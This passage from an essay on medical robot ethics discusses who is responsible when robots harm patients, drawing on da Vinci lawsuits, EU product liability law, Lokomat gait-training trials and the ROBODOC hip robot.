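Marino and Tamburrini could answer that people already live with blameless deaths. A patient may die of a drug reaction that no doctor could have predicted, and her family receives compensation at most. But a robot, unlike the drug, takes the place of a person who would have been answerable. If a porter had pushed a trolley into the woman, her husband could have asked whether the porter was looking where he was going. When a robot does the porter's job, he has nobody to ask, and compensation is no substitute for an answer. How much this matters depends on how often harm occurs even though everyone involved has taken reasonable care. People can still make bad decisions about whether to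 deploy a robot, how long to test it and what it should do in uncertain situations.

### Some errors are worse than others

One of these decisions is which kind of mistake a robot will tend to make. Santoro and colleagues call for research to help people anticipate a learning robot's harmful errors and deal with them selectively. In an invented example, a robot checks 1,000 times whether a person is nearby, and someone is there 100 of those times. Its engineers can choose between two detector settings.

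| Setting | People missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| B | 1 | 45 | 46 |

Setting A makes far fewer errors, but a false alarm may only stop the robot for a moment, while a miss may break someone's hip. If one miss is as bad as *w* false alarms, the total harm is 10*w* + 9 under setting A and *w* + 45 under setting B, so setting B does less harm whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

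For a robot that moves among frail patients, a miss is surely much worse than a false alarm. This is less obvious for a surgical robot, because stopping for no reason while a vessel is bleeding can also do harm. Staff who hear too many false alarms may also start to ignore them. Engineers can work out which combinations of misses and false alarms are possible, but how to weigh one against the other is an ethical question.

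The designers of Matthias's cancer program made such a choice. They knowingly accepted more false diagnoses among healthy people so that fewer cancers would go unnoticed. Matthias treats this as a reason to excuse the programmer, but whoever made the decision can be asked to defend it, even though she could not have predicted any particular diagnosis. She is still responsible for the setting under the control requirement, because she controlled it.

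After an accident, investigators also need to know whether the robot failed to detect the person or detected her and failed to stop. They could find out from a recorder that, like an aircraft's black box, stores what the robot sensed and what commands it issued. The recording would also help a court determine whether a broken sensor, a badly chosen setting or a careless user caused the accident. However, a recorder would not make the robot more predictable, and it might not explain why the software mistook a patient for furniture.

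### The da Vinci injuries

In his 2013 article, Datteri considered real injuries, drawing on reports of da Vinci operations in medical journals and the press. These included the failure of a robotic arm during a prostate operation and a botched operation that led to a lawsuit in 2010. Some of the problems came from faults such as a loose bolt or a programming bug, and others from negligence and poor training. He concluded that existing concepts and laws can properly settle most questions about who is responsible for such injuries. A loose bolt, for instance, raises the same legal questions in a robot as in any other hospital machine.

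Much more evidence is now available. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, report that between 2000 and 2013 the American regulator, the FDA, received reports of 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions connected with da Vinci, in about 1.75 million operations. For the following decade, *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses a set of 4,568 reports, of which 2,084 involved harm to a patient. A much larger share of the later reports involve harm, but this doesn't show that the robot became more dangerous, because many incidents go unreported and the later figures don't include the number of operations. Patients can also be harmed without any fault in the robot. In one reported case, a surgeon misidentified an artery and cut it, and the patient died.

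The lawsuits mostly support Datteri. Keenan and colleagues describe 61 American malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. Malfunctions make up three quarters of the earlier reports to the FDA, but most of the legal claims concern human error, above all negligent surgery. Courts and lawyers have handled both sorts of case with familiar legal methods. When a robot's arm moved by itself during a gallbladder operation and tore the patient's liver, the case settled for 700,000 dollars. After another patient died of an undetected bowel leak following a hysterectomy, the verdict assigned 40 per cent of the negligence to the surgeon, 40 per cent to a staffing agency and 20 per cent to the hospital. Manufacturers have duties too, and CTSNet's *Who Is Responsible for the Safe Introduction of New Surgical Technology?* describes a judgment against the maker of the da Vinci robot for failing to notify a hospital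 about a new user.

However, the defendants won 77.8 per cent of the verdicts between 2014 and 2021. A verdict for the surgeon settles the legal question, as Datteri said the law could, but the patient gets no compensation from the surgeon. This is a problem for Tamburrini's argument, which relies on liability without blame. Malpractice claims generally require proof of negligence, and there may have been none when a learning robot causes harm.

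These cases also don't test Matthias's argument, since da Vinci was following a surgeon's hands. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues expect responsibility to become less clear as surgical robots do more by themselves, because harm may then come from how surgeon, staff and robot interact rather than from a single failure. They propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms by which international traders agree who bears which risk at each stage of a shipment. A hospital and a manufacturer could use them to divide their responsibilities before anyone operates. The patient would not be a party to this agreement, so it should not limit what she can claim.

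### European law at the end of 2026

Guerra (2021), in *Evolving artificial intelligence and robotics in medicine, evolving European law*, looked to the American lawsuits for lessons about Europe. The EU has since replaced its main law on harmful products with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the revised Product Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Robots already used in hospitals remain under the 1985 rules.

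Under both directives, a patient who sues a manufacturer has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving a defect and its effect is very hard for an outsider when the machine learns. The new directive gives her access to evidence that the manufacturer holds. According to EUbusiness, if proof is still excessively difficult, a court may ask her to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's European representative.

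This is close to what Marino and Tamburrini wanted. Under the directive, courts must also consider a product's ability to go on learning after its sale, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely by saying, like the maker of Matthias's lift, that the machine had changed itself. Unpredictability can still give the manufacturer a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The control requirement therefore keeps a small role, even though liability under the directive does not depend on blame.

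A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients sue for negligence, for example when a hospital used an AI system carelessly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have demanded evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's conduct had caused the harm. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports, it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. A patient who blames the hospital must therefore rely on her own country's negligence law.

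The EU's Medical Device Regulation governs which devices companies may sell and how they must monitor them afterwards, but not who compensates whom. Keenan and colleagues describe its monitoring and reporting rules as stricter than those of the route by which da Vinci reached the American market. Monitoring affects responsibility because it changes what a manufacturer can foresee. Once reports have shown that a walking robot misjudges very light patients, for example, the manufacturer can no longer call a resulting injury unpredictable.

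All this helps a patient only if she can show a defect or negligence. Suppose a cancer program wrongly diagnoses one healthy person in twenty, as its documentation warns, and one of those misdiagnosed has needless surgery. A court might well find that the program was not defective and that her doctors were right to use it. She would have no claim, so liability would not fill the gap.

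## Harm from robots that work as designed

A program that wrongly diagnoses cancer in one healthy person in twenty may be working as its makers intended. In his 2013 article, Datteri argues that such harm from a robot's normal behaviour raises the new and hard questions about whether to deploy medical robots.

He regards many other questions about deployment as engineering problems, even if they seem ethical. For example, roboticists can find out whether a walking robot will stop when a patient's leg goes into spasm by testing its motors and force sensors, which they do anyway. The question seems ethical because it would be wrong to use a robot that kept pushing. The loose bolts and programming bugs behind some da Vinci injuries are similar, since everyone agrees that such faults should be prevented.

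A robot can harm a patient without malfunctioning. It might move a woman's legs exactly as programmed, every day for two months, and leave her walking worse than another treatment would have. The problem is how the movements affect her body, so testing the robot alone would not reveal it.

### The Lokomat

Datteri's example is the Lokomat, a Swiss robot for people who have trouble walking after a stroke or a spinal injury. A harness carries part of the patient's weight above a treadmill, and a motorised frame strapped to the legs moves them through a walking pattern. Without the robot, a therapist has to move the patient's legs by hand, which is tiring enough to limit how long the patient can practise.

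Hidler and Wall (2005), in *Alterations in muscle activation patterns during robotic-assisted walking*, recorded leg muscle activity in healthy people during 60 seconds of walking, both on an ordinary treadmill and in the Lokomat. They compared the muscles' activity in each of seven phases of the stride. In the Lokomat, the muscles at the front and back of the thigh worked harder while the leg swung forward, and the muscles that move the ankle worked less for most of the stride. Hidler and Wall attribute these changes to the Lokomat's frame, which restricts how the legs and pelvis can move.

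A minute of this does not harm a healthy person, but a stroke patient who trains in the frame for weeks might be worse off if her brain learns the muscle pattern she practises there. However, Hidler and Wall add, in a passage Datteri quotes, that restricting movement often helps early in recovery, because patients can find it overwhelming to control everything at once. Coenen and co-workers later reported more reassuring measurements on stroke patients, whose muscle activity was more symmetrical in the Lokomat and closer to that of healthy people on a treadmill. These patients could already walk fairly well, though.

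Two randomised trials compared the robot with a therapist. Hornby, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Enhanced gait-related improvements after therapist- versus robotic-assisted locomotor training*, studied 48 people who could walk but had long-standing effects of a stroke. Half had 12 half-hour treadmill sessions in the Lokomat, and the other half had the same number with a therapist. The therapist's patients gained more speed and spent longer standing on the weaker leg as they walked. Hidler, Nichols and colleagues (2009), in *Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat*, found a larger difference in people with more recent strokes. In a third trial, by Husemann and colleagues, the difference was small.

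| Trial | Training | Gain in speed with the Lokomat (metres per second) | Gain in speed with a therapist (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husemann and colleagues | 4 weeks | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Hornby and colleagues | 4 weeks | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Hidler and colleagues | 8 weeks | 0.12 | 0.25 |

In the eight-week trial, patients treated by a therapist gained about twice as much walking speed as those in the Lokomat group. With the extra 0.13 metres per second, a person would walk about 47 metres further in six minutes. The Lokomat patients also improved, so none of them would have had reason to think anything was wrong. If a smaller benefit counts as harm, only a comparison of treatments would show it.

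The evidence has weaknesses. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gives the 2009 trial 5 points out of 10. The trial's organisers did not hide the next patient's treatment assignment from the staff recruiting patients, and the people who measured the results knew who had trained in the robot. Hornby also co-authored that trial, so the two studies are not fully independent.

They also compared different ways of helping patients, as well as a machine with a human being. Hornby's therapist gave only as much help as each patient needed, while the robot guided every step in the same symmetrical way. This fits Datteri's caveat that his concern is with the therapy people program into the Lokomat, not with the machine, which he calls flexible and fully programmable. A better program might match or outperform a therapist. He treats the robot's restriction of the pelvis separately, as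 a structural drawback.

### Why prediction needs a theory of recovery

Writing a better program requires knowing what makes patients recover. Recovery depends partly on the brain, where intact areas may take over control of weakened muscles. Researchers can study this by sending magnetic pulses through the scalp to a small part of the motor cortex and recording which muscles respond. Repeating this at many points gives a rough map of the area that controls each muscle. Datteri cites some evidence that these areas grow as patients recover through active training.

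If the patient's own effort drives this growth, a robot that does most of the work could be giving her the wrong treatment, even if it works precisely. If repetition matters more, the robot has a large advantage because it never tires. An engineer cannot find out which is true by examining the robot.

Datteri had already made a similar argument about devices that connect to the brain in *Scientific models and ethical issues in hybrid bionic systems research* (Salvini, Datteri, Laschi and Dario, 2008), written with three colleagues from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna. A brain adapts to a device that it controls, so predicting the device's effects requires a model of how the brain coordinates movement and how it changes with use. Without such a model, nobody can say with much confidence how a prosthetic hand wired to a patient's nerves will affect the patient after ten years.

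Datteri argues that the robot would still depend on background assumptions if engineers had it copy a good therapist instead of relying on a theory. He imagines a therapist moving the Lokomat's frame together with a patient's legs while a neural network learns the pattern, so that the robot can reproduce it later. The assumptions in this case would be about what counts as good therapy.

Suppose the therapist lets a patient's knee wobble for a moment before supporting it so that he can try to correct it himself. A recording of the joint angles contains the wobble but not her reason for allowing it. If the engineers smooth it out as noise, the robot will help too early, and if they keep it, the robot will make every patient's knee wobble. To teach the robot to wait, they have to record how she responds to the patient as well as how the legs move, and they will do so only if they already suspect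 that waiting matters. Somebody therefore still has to decide which parts of the therapist's work to copy, even though copying may well capture skills she cannot put into words.

However, doctors often use treatments without a theory of how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and Hornby and colleagues did not need a theory of the brain to find that the robot did less well. A hospital could decide whether to use a particular program based on a long, careful trial. Datteri's argument is more convincing when applied to planning further research. The Lokomat's speed, support and guidance are adjustable, so nobody can test every combination on every kind of patient for years. A theory would help researchers choose which programs to test and judge whether results from people who can walk apply to people who cannot.

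Harm from normal behaviour is not entirely new either. A drug that causes stomach bleeding is often acting through its normal chemistry, and regulators have long required companies to look for such effects. The idea is newer to engineers, who usually test whether a machine does what they designed it to do.

### What later trials found

Much more evidence has accumulated since 2013. In *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke*, Mehrholz, Kugler and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 randomised trials of walking machines with 4,224 participants. People who used a machine in addition to physiotherapy were probably more likely to walk independently by the end of training. Their odds were 1.65 times as high, or about one extra independent walker for every nine people treated. They walked only 0.05 metres per second faster than people who had not used a machine, and 11 metres further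 in six minutes, which the reviewers treat as no real improvement.

The review's findings are more favorable to robots than those of the early trials, but its main results concern robots used alongside physiotherapy, whereas Hornby and colleagues used a robot in place of a therapist's hands. A hospital that buys a robot to employ fewer therapists therefore cannot rely on these results. Datteri quoted engineers who said that rehabilitation robots were meant to complement therapists, not replace them, but he suspected that saving money was one of the main motives for developing medical robots.

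The evidence is weakest on long-term effects, which are the subject of Datteri's article. According to the plain-language summary of Cochrane's review, *Do electronic or robotic gait-training devices help people walk better*, training lasted three to four weeks in most trials and never more than eight weeks. Only eight trials, with 569 people, checked later whether participants could walk independently. The estimated benefit was almost the same as at the end of training, with odds 1.64 times as high, but the true figure could lie anywhere between 0.77 and 3.48, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasts after training stops.

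Two trials published in September 2026 had different results. In *Robot-assisted gait training in people with subacute and chronic stroke*, Stampfer-Kountchev, Mildner and colleagues (2026) assigned 100 patients to four weeks of physiotherapy alone or to a programme of equal length in which a robot did part of the training. The robot moves the feet on two motorised plates and leaves the legs free. The researchers found no clear difference in walking or in everyday activities such as washing and dressing, but the robot group reported a larger improvement in their health. This may be a real benefit that walking tests miss. However, patients knew which treatment they were getting, so they may have reported feeling better because they enjoyed using an impressive machine.

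Najsrova, Fiedorova and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-assisted gait training yields superior functional gains in non-ambulatory subacute stroke patients*, analysed a small trial of patients who began training soon after a stroke. One group had 15 Lokomat sessions in addition to ordinary rehabilitation. After three months, 16 of its 17 patients had improved by at least two points on a six-level scale of walking ability, compared with 12 of 19 in the other group. The difference was largest among people who could hardly walk at first. Of these, 9 of 10 improved that much with the robot and 5 of 11 without it. A robot may well help most when a patient cannot take a step alone. But the groups were very small, the one without the robot had far more diabetics, and some of the benefit may come from extra practice.

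Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-assisted training for post-stroke lower-limb dysfunction*, examined 19 earlier reviews, all with favourable conclusions, and rated ten of them as low or critically low in quality. None of the 70 results they extracted rested on high-certainty evidence. The results were most consistent for balance and control of the legs, and less so for walking. *Effects of wearable lower-limb robotic exoskeleton–assisted gait training* also reports results favouring robots for balance and independent walking, but warns that the pooled trials cannot show whether the robots themselves caused the benefit.

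The definition of recovery also matters. *Can robot-assisted gait training improve walking and activity abilities*, which concerns spinal cord injuries, found no difference in leg strength across six studies with 167 participants, but greater independence in daily life across three studies with 141 participants. The two sets of studies only partly overlap, so the comparison is rough. Still, patients may become more independent without their legs getting stronger, and a program designed to strengthen their legs might not be the one that helps them become more independent.

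### ROBODOC

Jutta Weber's case study of surgical robots in Deliverable D5 discusses ROBODOC, another machine that could work accurately and still leave patients worse off. It mills a cavity in the thigh bone for the stem of an artificial hip. A surgeon working by hand shapes the cavity with rasps, and the robot's inventors expected a more exact cavity to give a better result.

An American randomised trial, reported in 1998, covered 65 operations with the robot and 62 without it. X-rays showed that the stems fitted better and were better positioned in the robot group. Robotic operations took longer and the patients lost more blood, which the investigators attributed to surgeons still learning the technique. Three thigh bones broke during conventional operations and none during robotic ones, but this is weak evidence that the robot prevents fractures. If three fractures were going to happen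 whatever the method, all three would fall in the conventional group by chance about one time in nine. Hip scores and answers to a health questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

The better fit made no measurable difference to patients. German surgeons still adopted the robot on a large scale, and the 1998 report also described 900 operations in Germany. An earlier German report on 490 patients had found no complications related to the system.

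A later randomised trial, *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (2003), was much less favourable. It confirmed that the robot was accurate and helped with planning, but many patients needed a second operation. In all of these operations, surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that keeps the pelvis level during walking. The investigators believed that muscle damage also explained why more of the new hips had dislocated. They concluded that the technology needed further development before widespread use could be justified.

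German patients went to court, and the leading judgment came from the Bundesgerichtshof, the country's highest civil court (*VI ZR 323/04*, 2006). It concerns what a surgeon must tell a patient about a new method. Erbsen (2006) explains in *Aktuelles Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* that a patient must be able to weigh the usual operation and its known risks against a new one whose dangers are not yet fully known. Nobody can list unknown risks, so a general but unmistakable warning is enough. The patient in this case lost because her injury was nerve damage, a risk her doctors had warned her about.

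The judgment suits Datteri's problem fairly well because it requires doctors to admit what they do not know. But a warning leaves the patient to assess a risk that her surgeon cannot assess either. Buchner (2006) asks in the subtitle of a commentary on the case, *Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden*, whether the answer is disclosure by doctors or preventive control.

After ROBODOC's troubles in Germany, the American regulator cleared it for hip replacement in 2008 and cleared its successor, TSolution One, for knee replacement in 2019. For this kind of clearance, a manufacturer has to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, but not that patients walk better than they would after surgery by hand.

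### Missing knowledge or a mechanical view of the body?

Datteri argues that robots behaving normally can cause harm because scientists do not yet know enough about how bodies respond to them. Weber argues that ROBODOC caused harm because its supporters viewed the body mechanically and paid too little attention to patients. On a mechanical view, a bad hip is a worn part, and a closer-fitting replacement must be an improvement. Her approach belongs to the critical side of ETHICBOTS, which questioned how makers of technology view human beings. Neither author compared the two explanations. Weber wrote first, and Datteri's article does not cite her study.

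Datteri and Weber recommend different remedies. If Datteri is right, hospitals should wait for better science, or help produce it, before they rely on a robot for long-term treatment. If Weber is right, more science of the same kind might not solve the problem, and patients should have a say in what engineers build and what researchers measure.

Datteri's explanation would gain support if competent people had looked for the harm and could not have predicted it from what anyone knew at the time. The Lokomat fits this description fairly well, because researchers measured its effects on muscles and compared it with therapists, and they still disagree about which patients it helps and why.

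Weber's view would gain support if the knowledge had been available and nobody had used it, or if patients had complained for years before surgeons took notice. The ROBODOC case partly fits this description, because surgeons have long known that damage to the gluteus medius causes a limp and did not need a new theory to check for it.

The American trial is evidence against her view. Its hip score covers pain, limping and everyday activities, which matter to patients, and the investigators found no difference. The damage in the later trial may therefore have depended on how surgeons opened the hip to make room for the robot, much as the Lokomat's results may depend on its program. The best evidence would be the German clinics' records, which could show when patients first reported limping and what their surgeons did about it.
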